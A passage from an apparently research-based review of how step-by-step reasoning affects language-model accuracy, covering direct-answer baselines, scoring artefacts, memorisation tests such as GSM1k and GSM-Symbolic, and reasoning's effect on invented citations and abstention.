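The best evidence on whether forcing harms performance comes from short answers that models gave when asked, without being forced. These answers contain almost no reasoning, so if forcing did harm, they should score higher than forced answers to the same questions. In the panel's median model, they scored 0.1 points lower on MATH-500 and 3.4 points lower on GSM8K. But this comparison covers only the questions that models answered briefly. Models tended to reason at length on harder questions, and forcing could still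 harm performance on those.

Ariel and colleagues also checked whether badly formatted forced answers caused the reversals. On BIG-Bench Hard, they restricted the model's output to the permitted answers so that every forced answer was readable. Switching baselines still reversed 21% of pairs.

Forcing a bare answer changed the behaviour of some models, but in the clearest case it raised the score, contrary to the objection that forcing handicaps models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B almost never wrote out working when asked for a bare answer, yet it scored 36.2% on MATH-500 when asked and 50.7% when forced. Starting the reply for it apparently helped. With this model excluded, the baselines still disagreed on 17% to 18% of pairs on the three main benchmarks. On this evidence, forcing is not a general handicap, but it can change one model's score by more than ten points for reasons unrelated to reasoning.

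Starting the reply doesn't reliably prevent reasoning without the cutoff. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) began the replies of four models with an open answer box and let them continue. Some models reasoned inside the box, or filled it and then explained or revised the answer. Lei and colleagues scored only the first box, and accuracy on open-ended mathematics was 32.8%, compared with 83.8% when the reasoning mode was switched off. The 51-point difference doesn't measure the handicap, because nearly all the open-ended answers in the switched-off condition contained reasoning.

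### Wording, answer format and scoring

The requested baseline is sensitive to the wording of a single sentence in the prompt. Ariel and colleagues wrote four versions of the request for a final answer and kept the rest of the prompt the same. Swapping one version for another reversed the order of 13% of model pairs on GSM8K under the requested baseline, but only 1% under the forced one. With no instruction about working, the two baselines disagreed on 49.8% of pairs, about as often as two random rankings would. Even when the prompt forbade any working "under any circumstances", models gave long answers a third of the time. Accuracy under the forced baseline stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% throughout.

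How often a model writes out its reasoning also depends on the kind of answer required. Lei and colleagues tested six models with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum, and had a judge look for explicit reasoning in the visible reply. The judge found it in 5% of answers to yes-or-no questions, 46% to multiple-choice questions and nearly 100% to open-ended mathematics questions. A strict instruction to answer without reasoning cut these shares to 0.1%, 5% and 62%. It also lowered accuracy on the open-ended questions by about 15 points in the five models whose reasoning mode could be fully disabled.

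These benchmarks differ in subject as well as format, so Lei and colleagues also rewrote one set of mathematics questions in all three formats. Qwen3-32B reasoned in 37% of its replies when it only had to confirm or reject a proposed answer, 87% when it chose from a list and 90% when it had to produce the answer itself. A requested baseline is therefore likely to hide more of the gain on open-ended calculation than on yes-or-no questions, so comparisons of gains between benchmarks need to account for question format.

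Scoring can also inflate the gain from chain-of-thought. Ariel and colleagues asked for the answer in a box in every prompt, and their strict scoring rejected any answer without one. When asked for a bare answer on GSM8K, the larger model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, usually left out the box. Under strict scoring, it got 11.4% in the requested baseline and gained 85.4 points from chain-of-thought. When they also accepted correct answers in the wrong format, the baseline rose to 40.2% and the gain fell to 56.8 points, so nearly 29 points of the apparent gain came from missing boxes.

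A score far below chance usually points to a problem of this kind. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that Kimi-K2.5 got only 3% right when asked to label texts as positive or negative without reasoning, and concludes that the model cannot function without it. The researchers tried three versions of the direct prompt to rule out a formatting problem. But guessing would score about 50% on a balanced set, so a score of 3% more likely means that most replies contained no readable answer, perhaps because the model was still reasoning when its reply ended.

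### When reasoning cannot be switched off

Turning off a model's reasoning mode doesn't guarantee a direct answer. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a judge read replies from three Qwen3 models with reasoning mode off. The judge found reasoning in 92% to 100% of the replies. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B wrote about 4,060 tokens per answer with reasoning off, compared with about 1,730 for an older Qwen model of similar size that has no reasoning mode.

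Further training can make a model reason more even when its reasoning mode is off. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with its reasoning mode off. In that mode, its accuracy on competition problems rose from 17% to 43%, and its replies grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. The researchers then took the part of the model's internal activity that distinguishes the two modes and reset it to its value before this training, and 75% of the improvement disappeared. A new version of a model may therefore score better with reasoning off only because it reasons more in that mode.

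Ariel and colleagues note that the current flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reason by default and reject requests to turn reasoning off. With these models, an evaluator can instead ask for a short answer or, where the interface allows it, write the start of the model's reply. The two methods may give different results, and *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) sensibly lists accuracy for a requested direct answer separately from accuracy for an answer extracted before any reasoning. Where the developer offers levels of reasoning effort, comparing the lowest with a higher one is also informative, but it doesn't show the effect of having reasoning at all.

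A short visible reply from such a model is weak evidence that it did not reason step by step, because its reasoning may have been long but hidden. The evaluator should check how many reasoning tokens were billed. Ariel and colleagues did this for Qwen4-Max and found zero.

Careful prompting can also bring a requested baseline close to a forced one. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 through interfaces that, they report, did not let them write the start of the model's reply. They adjusted their prompts and then measured where the answer began in each reply. On GSM8K, it began around the 28th character on average for all three, which leaves room for a phrase like "The final answer is" but not for much working.

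Results for Llama 3.1 70B, which both teams tested, suggest that Sprague and colleagues' direct prompts succeeded in preventing reasoning. They measured the model's direct accuracy on GSM8K at 37.0%. Ariel and colleagues found 34.5% when they forced a direct answer and 56.4% when they only requested one, because 41% of the requested answers were long. The direct scores that Sprague and colleagues report for the 2024 models are therefore probably close to forced ones, although the average position of the answer within replies can hide a minority that included reasoning.

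### What an evaluator should report

A reader can interpret a gain from chain-of-thought only if the evaluator reports how the direct answers came about. That means giving:

- The exact wording of both prompts, and whether the evaluator started the reply or cut it off.
- Each model's share of long direct answers, with the cutoff used. Counting only the text before the answer is slightly better, because some models answer first and explain afterwards. On GSM8K this lowered the average share in the panel from 43.5% to 39.3%.
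- The number of hidden reasoning tokens in each condition.
- The share of replies that hit the length limit. When Ariel and colleagues switched on the built-in reasoning of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, it scored only 55.3% on GSM8K, compared with 96.3% for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, because 42.2% of its replies ran into a limit of 30,720 tokens and counted as wrong.
- The share of unreadable answers in each condition, and accuracy under both strict and lenient scoring.

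Unreadable answers can also make a gain look too small. Sprague and colleagues measured Llama 3.1 70B at 85.6% on GSM8K with chain-of-thought, but their software could not extract an answer from 10.5% of the replies. If the software counted those replies as wrong, the model was right in about 96% of the rest, close to the 95.1% that Ariel and colleagues found with lenient scoring.

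## What step-by-step prompting does for calculation and logic

Step-by-step prompting made 2024 models much more accurate at calculation and somewhat more accurate at formal logic, but it made little difference on most other kinds of question. It probably helps because a model can write down an intermediate result and use it in the next step. However, the model can use a written mistake in the same way, and some written steps don't affect the answer.

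### How written steps split up a calculation

Suppose a shop buys 36 boxes of 24 pens, throws away 58 broken ones and sells the rest in packs of 7. How many full packs can it make? A model that answers immediately has to produce "115" with only the question to work from. Many models treat a three-digit number as a single token, so the multiplication, subtraction and division must all fit into the computation for that one token.

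A model that writes out its working can do one operation at a time:

- 36 × 24 = 864
- 864 − 58 = 806
- 806 ÷ 7 = 115, remainder 1

Each line needs only numbers that are already in the text, so a long calculation becomes a series of short ones.

The weakness is that the model usually treats its earlier lines as correct. If it writes 36 × 24 = 854, it will go on to 796 and then to 113 packs. Both later calculations are done correctly, but the answer is wrong because they start from the wrong product. If each of *n* steps is correct with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the whole chain is correct with probability *p*ⁿ.

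Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, provide a realistic value for *p*. They extracted the equations from the worked answers of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, to the grade-school problems in GSM8K, and found that 98.9% were correct. With four equations per problem, about 4% of solutions would contain at least one arithmetic error (1 − 0.989⁴). But the model got about 15% of the problems wrong, so most of its wrong answers probably came from setting up the wrong calculation.

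### Gains by type of task

Step-by-step prompting raised accuracy on GSM8K from 17.9% to 56.9% in the 2022 paper that made the method popular, according to *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (Romanov and Niederer, 2025). To find out which tasks benefit, Sprague and colleagues later searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared step-by-step with direct prompting, in 1,218 experiments. Step-by-step prompting raised accuracy by 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a graph, by 12.3 on mathematics and by 6.9 on logical reasoning. On all other tasks, average accuracy rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

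They also ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves, using direct prompts that mostly stopped the models from writing out their working. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Type of task | Average of 14 models | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.6 | 26.8 | 20.3 | 23.1 | 30.0 |
| Symbolic and logical | 10.9 | 12.6 | 13.9 | 9.7 | 11.0 |
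| Knowledge | 4.2 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Soft reasoning (everyday inference from a text) | 2.0 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Common sense | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 | −2.1 | 0.5 |

The gain on mathematics is more than twice the average gain in the published papers. This may be partly because many published comparisons let the model reason in the control condition.

Even the larger figure is probably too low. One of the four mathematics datasets is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, so guessing would score 25%. All 14 models scored between 18% and 28% with either prompt, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better than the small and much older Llama 2 7B. These scores suggest a fault in the test set-up. Without GPQA, GPT-4o's gain on mathematics is about 36 points.

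Results on logic were less consistent. FOLIO tests whether a model can tell if a conclusion follows from a set of statements. Step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4o's accuracy on it from 62.6% to 79.8%, but Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell slightly, from 74.4% to 73.9%. On logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, GPT-4o improved from 30.0% to 37.8%.

Some of the largest gains outside mathematics came on stories in which objects move around and the reader has to work out where a character would look for them. All four models named in the table gained 16 to 22 points. This fits the mechanism, since the task requires tracking many small changes.

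Results were similar on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. As much as 95% of the gain from step-by-step prompting came from items where the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign. The prompting did help on some tasks without symbols, but Sprague and colleagues found no feature of the non-mathematical questions that predicted when it would help.

### Planning a solution and carrying it out

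Written steps might help a model plan a calculation or carry it out. In one problem that Sprague and colleagues used, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20%. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and carrying it out gives 40. A model that multiplies 48 by 0.8 has made a planning error, which careful arithmetic cannot correct.

To separate the two, the researchers had models first write a formal plan, which was a Python program for mathematics and a set of logical statements for logic. The models then answered directly from the plan, worked through it step by step, or passed it to software that could execute it.

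On many datasets, having a plan accounted for only a minority of the gain from step-by-step prompting. Models also needed to work through the plan in writing, especially on mathematics. Software did even better in most cases. Step-by-step prompting therefore seems to help mostly with carrying out a plan, which a calculator or a program does more reliably.

### Fresh questions as a test for memorised answers

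GSM8K and its worked solutions have been public since 2021. A model trained on them might reproduce a solution from memory, and the output would look just like reasoning. Memorised test questions are therefore a confound in any evaluation that uses a public benchmark.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested for this with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. Human annotators wrote the problems without help from language models. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem for which the answers differed. The team also dropped problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

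GSM8K and GSM1k were very similar in difficulty. When annotators saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems.

Every model saw five worked examples before each question. These are some of the results:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Difference |
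|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024 preview) | 89.5% | 89.0% | −0.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | −6.3 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |

GPT-4o's accuracy on grade-school problems was therefore not mainly due to memory. The difference between its scores on the old and new problems has a 95% margin of about two points either way with sets of this size, so memory may still have had a small effect. Even Phi-2, which did lose accuracy, solved half of the new problems.

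Memorisation explains only part of the drop in the weaker models. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K test questions, since models tend to assign higher probability to text from their training data. Models that gave the questions a higher probability also tended to drop more on GSM1k, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the largest drops, 7.2 points, was in a model that gave them a relatively low probability. Its developers had trained it with feedback on individual solution steps, which may have taught it GSM8K's solution methods without showing it the questions.

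Differences for single models also depended on the prompt. With another set of worked examples, the April preview of Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 3.5 points on the new questions instead of 0.5. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, likewise found that small changes in prompting and scoring can greatly change one model's results. The pattern across many models is therefore better evidence than any one model's result.

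GSM1k also does not measure how much step-by-step prompting adds to GPT-4o's accuracy, because Zhang and colleagues did not run a direct-answer condition. Their results do show that GPT-4o's accuracy with steps carries over to new questions.

### Changed numbers and irrelevant details

Mirzadeh and colleagues instead altered existing questions. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates whose names and numbers could be changed, then generated 50 versions of each. They also made harder versions by adding one or two conditions. For example, a question about the price of a phone call gained a further price cut after 25 minutes, and then a discount on bills over $10.

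The problems in a final set, GSM-NoOp, include a detail that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. One problem asks how many kiwis Oliver has after picking 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

All 25 models received eight worked examples and a step-by-step prompt. The table shows accuracy for four of them.

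| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | One extra condition | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 81.1% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |

Changing the names and numbers in the problems made almost no difference to GPT-4o's accuracy. Adding conditions made the smaller models much less accurate, and arithmetic errors cannot explain most of this drop. In Gemma 2 9B's answers to the hardest version, 97.1% of the equations were still correct. Even with eight equations per answer, that error rate would affect about 21% of answers, but the model got 58% wrong.

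The irrelevant details did the most damage, and they caused planning errors. In one question, o1-preview had to add up today's prices and was also told that prices were 10% lower last year. Its arithmetic was correct throughout, but it wrongly took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns from their training data and cannot reason logically. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for the drop. A student who has learned that every number in a school problem matters might make the same mistake. Some questions also make the mistake more likely, such as one that asks how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves". The researchers did not test people on these questions, so it is unclear how much of the drop is specific to language models.

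### The dispute over GSM-Symbolic's statistics

Critics have mostly attacked the claim that accuracy falls when only names and numbers change. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this by comparing a model's 50 scores on the new versions with its score on the original questions. They treated the original score as exact, but it comes from only 100 questions. For o1-preview, that score has a standard error of √(0.96 × 0.04 / 100), or about 2 percentage points, so the fall from 96.0% to 92.7% could be due to chance.

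Ivanova and colleagues made this objection in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025) and argued for a test that allows for uncertainty in both scores. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be statistically significant under the assumptions of such a test. They reply that those assumptions are wrong for reasoning, because someone should solve every version of a problem they understand and fail every version of one they don't. They therefore treat any variation between versions as a sign that understanding is missing.

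This reply changes the claim. Variation between versions shows that a model falls short of an ideal reasoner. It would suggest an inflated benchmark score only if the model did worse on new versions than on the originals, and variation alone doesn't show that.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran the experiment on 20 of the open models. They used a model of the form

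log-odds(correct) = *a* + *bV* + *u*,

where *V* is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original question, *b* is the effect of being a new version, and *u* is a separate adjustment for the difficulty of each template. This takes into account that 50 versions of one problem are not 50 independent problems.

The effect was significant in 8 of the 20 models, before any correction for testing 20 models. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. In five of the eight, the effect disappeared under all four alternative prompts the team tried.

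Changing names and numbers seems to hurt some small open models, but the effect is neither general nor stable. Długosz and colleagues left out OpenAI's models and the questions with extra conditions or irrelevant details, so their criticism doesn't apply to the largest drops in the original study. Those drops are also far too big to be sampling error.

### When writing steps lowers accuracy

The largest reported loss is a 36.3% fall for o1-preview on cognitive tasks, which Romanov and Niederer list, citing R. Liu and colleagues. Their table doesn't identify the baseline. Because o1-preview reasons by default, the comparison was presumably with a different model, so the figure may reflect other differences between the two models as well as the effect of reasoning.

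Sprague and colleagues tested each model with and without step-by-step prompting, and the losses they found are mostly smaller. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 2.3 to 5.2 points lower with step-by-step prompting on each of five common-sense datasets. On stories that ask how to assign people to jobs, the prompting lowered the accuracy of 10 of the 14 models, by as much as 14.4 points, but raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 17.2.

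The job-assignment result may have more to do with the prompt than with reasoning. When Sprague and colleagues added worked examples, step-by-step prompting began to help on this dataset. They think the examples made the final step clearer than the instructions had. An evaluator who finds that step-by-step prompting reduces accuracy should therefore first check whether the model understood the task and whether the scoring software could read its longer replies.

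### Written steps that did not produce the answer

The steps in a worked answer may not show how the model reached its result. Researchers call written reasoning unfaithful when the answer came from something else, such as a memorised solution or a guess that the steps then justify. This is possible because the model computes each token from the whole text so far, including the question, so it can reach an answer without relying on the steps in between.

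When a reply gives the answer first and explains it afterwards, as some models do when asked for a bare answer, the explanation can't have produced the answer. The written steps also may not have produced a correct answer that follows a wrong step, though sometimes the step only lacks a justification or two errors cancel out. Such answers were common on the hardest problems in ProcessBench.

Comparing a model's accuracy with and without steps gives a rough idea of how often it didn't need them. If a model is right on a share *F* of questions when forced to answer directly and *C* with steps, it must be right both ways on at least *F* + *C* − 1 of them. For Llama 3.1 70B on GSM8K, Ariel and colleagues measured 34.5% without steps and 95.1% with them, so the model didn't need the steps on at least about 30% of the questions. For GPT-4o on common-sense questions, the averages from Sprague and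 colleagues give a minimum of 75%. The model may still have used its steps on these questions, but its correct answers aren't evidence that it did.

A more direct test is to stop the reasoning partway and force an answer, or insert a mistake into the reasoning, and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same however the steps are altered, the model was not relying on them.

Written steps are of limited use as an error check. A reader or a verifier can catch a false line such as 36 × 24 = 854, and o1-preview's working on the price question shows exactly where it went wrong. But checking the steps won't reveal the real cause of an error if that cause never appears in them, and a plausible argument may make the wrong answer more convincing. Steps are probably most informative on problems the model cannot solve without them, which include most of the long calculations in the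 2024 tests.

### Calculation and logic in late 2026

The scores above don't describe current models, which need far less written working for grade-school arithmetic. In the tests by Ariel and colleagues, steps raised Qwen4-Max's GSM8K score by only 6.1 points over its forced baseline. A less accurate model scored 96.3% with steps, so Qwen4-Max must have solved roughly 90% of the problems without them. Steps helped it much more on competition problems.

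Some of that 90% could reflect memorised answers, because GSM8K has been public for five years. GSM1k may no longer be a reliable check for this. Zhang and colleagues committed to publishing it by June 2025, so newer models may have trained on it. The GSM-Symbolic templates are also public, but an evaluator can still use them to generate problems with new numbers.

Unpublished problems avoid this confound, and current models can do very well on them, as GPT-6 Astra did on the physics problems in TheoPhysEval. Such models reason by default, so a user who adds "think step by step" is asking for something they already do.

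## What step-by-step prompting does for references and recalled facts

Step-by-step reasoning is a much less dependable defence against invented references than against wrong sums. It seems to help some models recall facts or admit that they don't know them, but it leaves others no better. In one experiment, two models altered or invented more records when reasoning was turned on. Most of the evidence comes from comparisons that changed something besides the reasoning.

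### Why a model can only recall a reference

A reference can't be worked out by reasoning, as the answer to a sum can. For example, the paper that introduced Autoformer, a forecasting model, is on pages 22419–22430 of its conference proceedings, and no reasoning about its title or subject leads to those numbers.

Suppose that a model has learned a share *K* of the facts in a test and retrieves a share *r* of those. Leaving out lucky guesses, its accuracy is

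*A* = *Kr*.

Reasoning can raise *r*, the share of stored answers that the model retrieves, but *K*, the share of questions whose answers it has stored, stays the same once training ends. If *K* is 0.6 and *r* is 0.7 (invented numbers), the model answers 42% of the questions correctly. Perfect retrieval would raise this to 60%. For the other 40%, the model can only guess or say that it doesn't know.

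Written reasoning could reduce errors by helping the model recall information or admit that it doesn't know. It could also increase errors, because a model that reasons at length about a request may produce a reference that fits the request better than it fits the facts.

### Written steps as an aid to recall

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, cite research suggesting that reasoning improves retrieval in two ways. It gives the model more computation before it answers, and the text the model writes can link the question to the stored fact. For example, a model asked who wrote a paper might first write down the method and the laboratory, and those words could make the right surnames more likely.

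A wrong fact can enter the reasoning in the same way. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and reports, describes a study of this within a single model. Extra computation improved recall, but answers were correct less often when the reasoning contained a wrong fact. The wrong facts may not have caused the wrong answers, since a hard question could produce both. The researchers would have had to insert wrong facts themselves to test whether they did.

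How a developer trains a model to reason may also matter. Yu and colleagues summarise a comparison of 12 pairs of systems on two sets of factual questions. Developers trained four of the reasoning models first on worked examples and then with rewards, and all four improved on both sets. The three trained with rewards alone got worse on trivia questions. But the training data and the rewards changed together, so the comparison can't show which of them made the difference, or whether reasoning itself did.

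Sprague and colleagues found that prompting an ordinary model to reason had little effect on its recall for knowledge questions, and Ariel and colleagues found the same on HotpotQA.

### Medical tests that favour step-by-step prompting

The most favourable results come from medicine. *Med-HALT* (2023) introduced a benchmark for medical hallucination in language models. Three of its seven tests concern reasoning: the model must judge a suggested answer, identify when none of the listed options is right, or recognise a nonsensical question. The other four test memory by requiring the model to supply the PubMed link for an abstract or a title, or the title for a link or a PubMed number.

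Researchers later ran GPT-4o, o1-preview, Gemini 1.5 Flash and other models on the benchmark in five conditions: the question alone, with instructions to be accurate, with "Let's think step by step", with retrieved medical knowledge, and with web search. In the latest version of the analysis, which covers 11 models, step-by-step prompting significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of comparisons, after correction for multiple tests. The share of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers that were free of hallucination rose from 87.6% to more than 97%.

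These results are weaker evidence about references than they look. The 86.4% figure combines reasoning and memory tests, so it doesn't show how often the prompt helped with titles and links. Doctors who examined remaining hallucinations attributed 64% to 72% of them to failures in reasoning about causes or time rather than gaps in knowledge. If many of the original errors were also reasoning failures, the prompt could have achieved most of its effect without improving recall.

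The control prompt was the question alone, and nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning, so the comparison may understate the effect of reasoning. The result for Gemini 2.5 Pro is puzzling because that model reasons by default, yet the extra sentence removed more than three-quarters of its errors. A difference in answer format or length could explain part of this.

The benchmark's score also gives no credit for admitting ignorance. A correct answer earns 1 point and any other answer loses 0.25. If *a* is the share of correct answers, the average score is

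*S* = *a* − 0.25(1 − *a*) = 1.25*a* − 0.25.

So *S* is accuracy on a different scale. A guess with a 20% chance of being right scores zero on average. A model that declines to name a paper loses as many points as one that invents it. Caution raises the score only on tests where rejecting the question is the right answer.

The researchers also scored each reply by averaging its similarity in meaning to the correct answer and to the original question. Restating the question, as step-by-step answers often do, can raise this score. Similarity of meaning is also a poor test of a PubMed link, because one wrong digit leads to another paper.

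### Comparisons that change more than the reasoning

Models differ so much in how often they invent references that comparing a reasoning model with a different model is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) collected 375,440 references from 13 models across 40 fields of computer science. They counted a reference as invalid if they found no work with a title more than 90% similar. The share of invalid references ranged from 14.23% to 94.93% across models.

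The range is 80 points, so the choice of models could make reasoning look very helpful or very harmful. Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off avoids this problem, but only if nothing else changes. Xu and colleagues also tested models with web search and reasoning switched on together, so any improvement in those tests could come from either.

The same confound affects comparisons on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one accepted answer each. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) report in *HALLUHARD* that a search version of GPT-4o reached 90% on it and that GPT-5 with reasoning and search reached 95.1%. GPT-5 was a newer model as well as a reasoning one. Both systems could look up the answers, so we can learn almost nothing about recall from their scores. The scores also have little room to improve, because about 3% of the benchmark's items are faulty.

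Developers report results on PersonQA, a test of facts about people, in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Yu and colleagues point out that these results apply to a named system and a dated procedure, and can't be ranked together with scores from other tests. A higher hallucination rate for a reasoning model than for another model is a reason to investigate, but the gap may come from differences in training data or in how readily the models answer.

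### Reasoning effort and claims with citations

Fan and colleagues also ran a more useful comparison, changing the reasoning effort within the same model. They asked questions about law, medical guidelines, research papers and programming, and told the models to cite sources for factual claims. They then used a second model to generate two follow-up questions, so each conversation contained three answers.

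For each of the first three subjects, the team used 100 starting questions and sampled up to five claims from every answer, which gave at most 1,500 claims per model. An automatic judge searched for each cited source and read its full text where possible. A claim counted as hallucinated if the reference was wrong or the source didn't support the claim. On a sample of about 120 claims, the judge agreed with two human annotators 97% of the time about references and 88% about content.

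The table gives the results for legal questions. The last column is the hallucination rate multiplied by the number of claims.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Different references cited | Claims sampled | Hallucination rate | Hallucinated claims in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 647 | 1,267 | 46.4% | 588 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 798 | 1,449 | 28.8% | 417 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 882 | 1,472 | 33.5% | 493 |
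| GPT-5.2 | High | 920 | 1,477 | 25.7% | 380 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | 734 | 1,184 | 46.2% | 547 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Medium | 895 | 1,389 | 44.7% | 621 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 1,073 | 1,454 | 44.8% | 651 |

Switching reasoning on clearly helped GPT-5.2. Increasing the reasoning effort further had no consistent effect, and the rise between low and medium effort may be due to chance. Claims from one conversation are not independent, because models repeat their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in first answers appeared again later in the conversation.

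For Claude Opus 4.5, the hallucination rate hardly changed as effort increased, but the model cited more sources and made more claims, so the number of hallucinated claims in the sample rose by about 19% between low and high effort. The true rise could be larger or smaller, because the team sampled at most five claims per answer. The rate is enough for someone who relies on one claim from an answer, but someone who has to check every citation before filing a legal document also needs to know how many false ones to expect.

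Reasoning didn't help GPT-5.2 on every subject. At the default setting, it lowered the model's hallucination rate from 46.4% to 33.5% on law and from 79.4% to 75.3% on research questions, but the rate on medical guidelines rose from 72.7% to 74.0%. Over all four subjects, DeepSeek's version with reasoning averaged 76.8% and its version without reasoning averaged 75.8%, so reasoning made no real difference.

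These rates combine two kinds of failure. When GPT-5.2 answered research questions with reasoning on, 28.1% of its claims had a wrong reference and 73.8% had content that the source didn't support. So most of the hallucinations were about what a paper contains, not whether it exists. The breakdown compares models with and without search, so it doesn't show whether reasoning made the references more accurate.

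### Whether reasoning leads a model to admit ignorance

Long answers with citations rarely include a plain "I don't know", so Fan and colleagues measured abstention with 350 short questions about obscure or invented things, such as works by little-known artists and papers with fewer than 50 citations. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more often with reasoning on, especially when the obscure item existed. DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less often with reasoning on. So reasoning can make a model more cautious, but it doesn't do so reliably.

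Jung and Gonen studied abstention on a much larger scale. They recombined pieces of real terms and names to create 62,411 concepts, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They asked models whether each concept existed, what it meant, when it originated or where it came from, and counted any reply that didn't abstain as a hallucination.

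They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at two levels of reasoning. These are its hallucination rates on invented terms:

| Question | Low reasoning | Medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| What does it mean? | 54.8% | 41.0% |
| When did it originate? | 55.0% | 30.5% |
| Where did it come from? | 72.7% | 43.9% |

With more reasoning, the model hallucinated less on every question and invented fewer names of events and works. However, the rates cover only replies that reached a final answer, and at medium and high effort the model often hit the length limit while still reasoning.

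A reader can work out how much the missing replies might matter. Suppose that every low-effort reply finished, but a share *u* of the medium-effort replies did not, and that all of those would have been hallucinations. For the question about meaning, the improvement disappears when

41.0(1 − *u*) + 100*u* = 54.8,

which gives a *u* of about 23%. For the question about place, it would take about 51%. The improvement on place is therefore hard to explain away, while the one on meaning depends more on how many replies were missing.

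Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more than non-reasoning ones. The evidence is weaker here because it compares different models, and Gemma 3 12B is a clear exception. It had no special reasoning training, yet its hallucination rate averaged 69% over the four questions about terms, compared with 47% for GPT-OSS-20B at low effort and 45% for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. Newer models weren't always better either, as Gemini 3.6 Flash averaged 22% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 17%.

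At low effort, GPT-OSS-20B wrongly accepted only 4% of the invented terms when asked directly whether they existed, but accepted 73% when asked where they came from. It could recognise many of the inventions, but usually didn't when the question implied they were real. Prompting the model to decide whether a paper exists before describing it might therefore work better than a general instruction to think step by step. The benchmark doesn't test this, because it asks each question separately.

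Abstention rates can also mislead in two ways. The models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on common real ones, so a test needs both kinds of concept. Abstaining replies can also contain errors, and Jung and Gonen found false or invented information in 17% of the 64 they read. One model declined to confirm a made-up "Delta Air train crash", then described a 2017 incident that had not happened.

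### When a request conflicts with what the model knows

The tests so far mostly asked for information that a model recalled poorly or not at all. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (Niimi, 2026) studied requests that a model could meet only by passing over what it recalled most easily. Computer scientists publish much of their most important work at conferences, so a model asked for famous papers will tend to recall conference papers. Niimi asked for ten famous peer-reviewed journal articles on each of 25 topics, such as diffusion models and federated learning.

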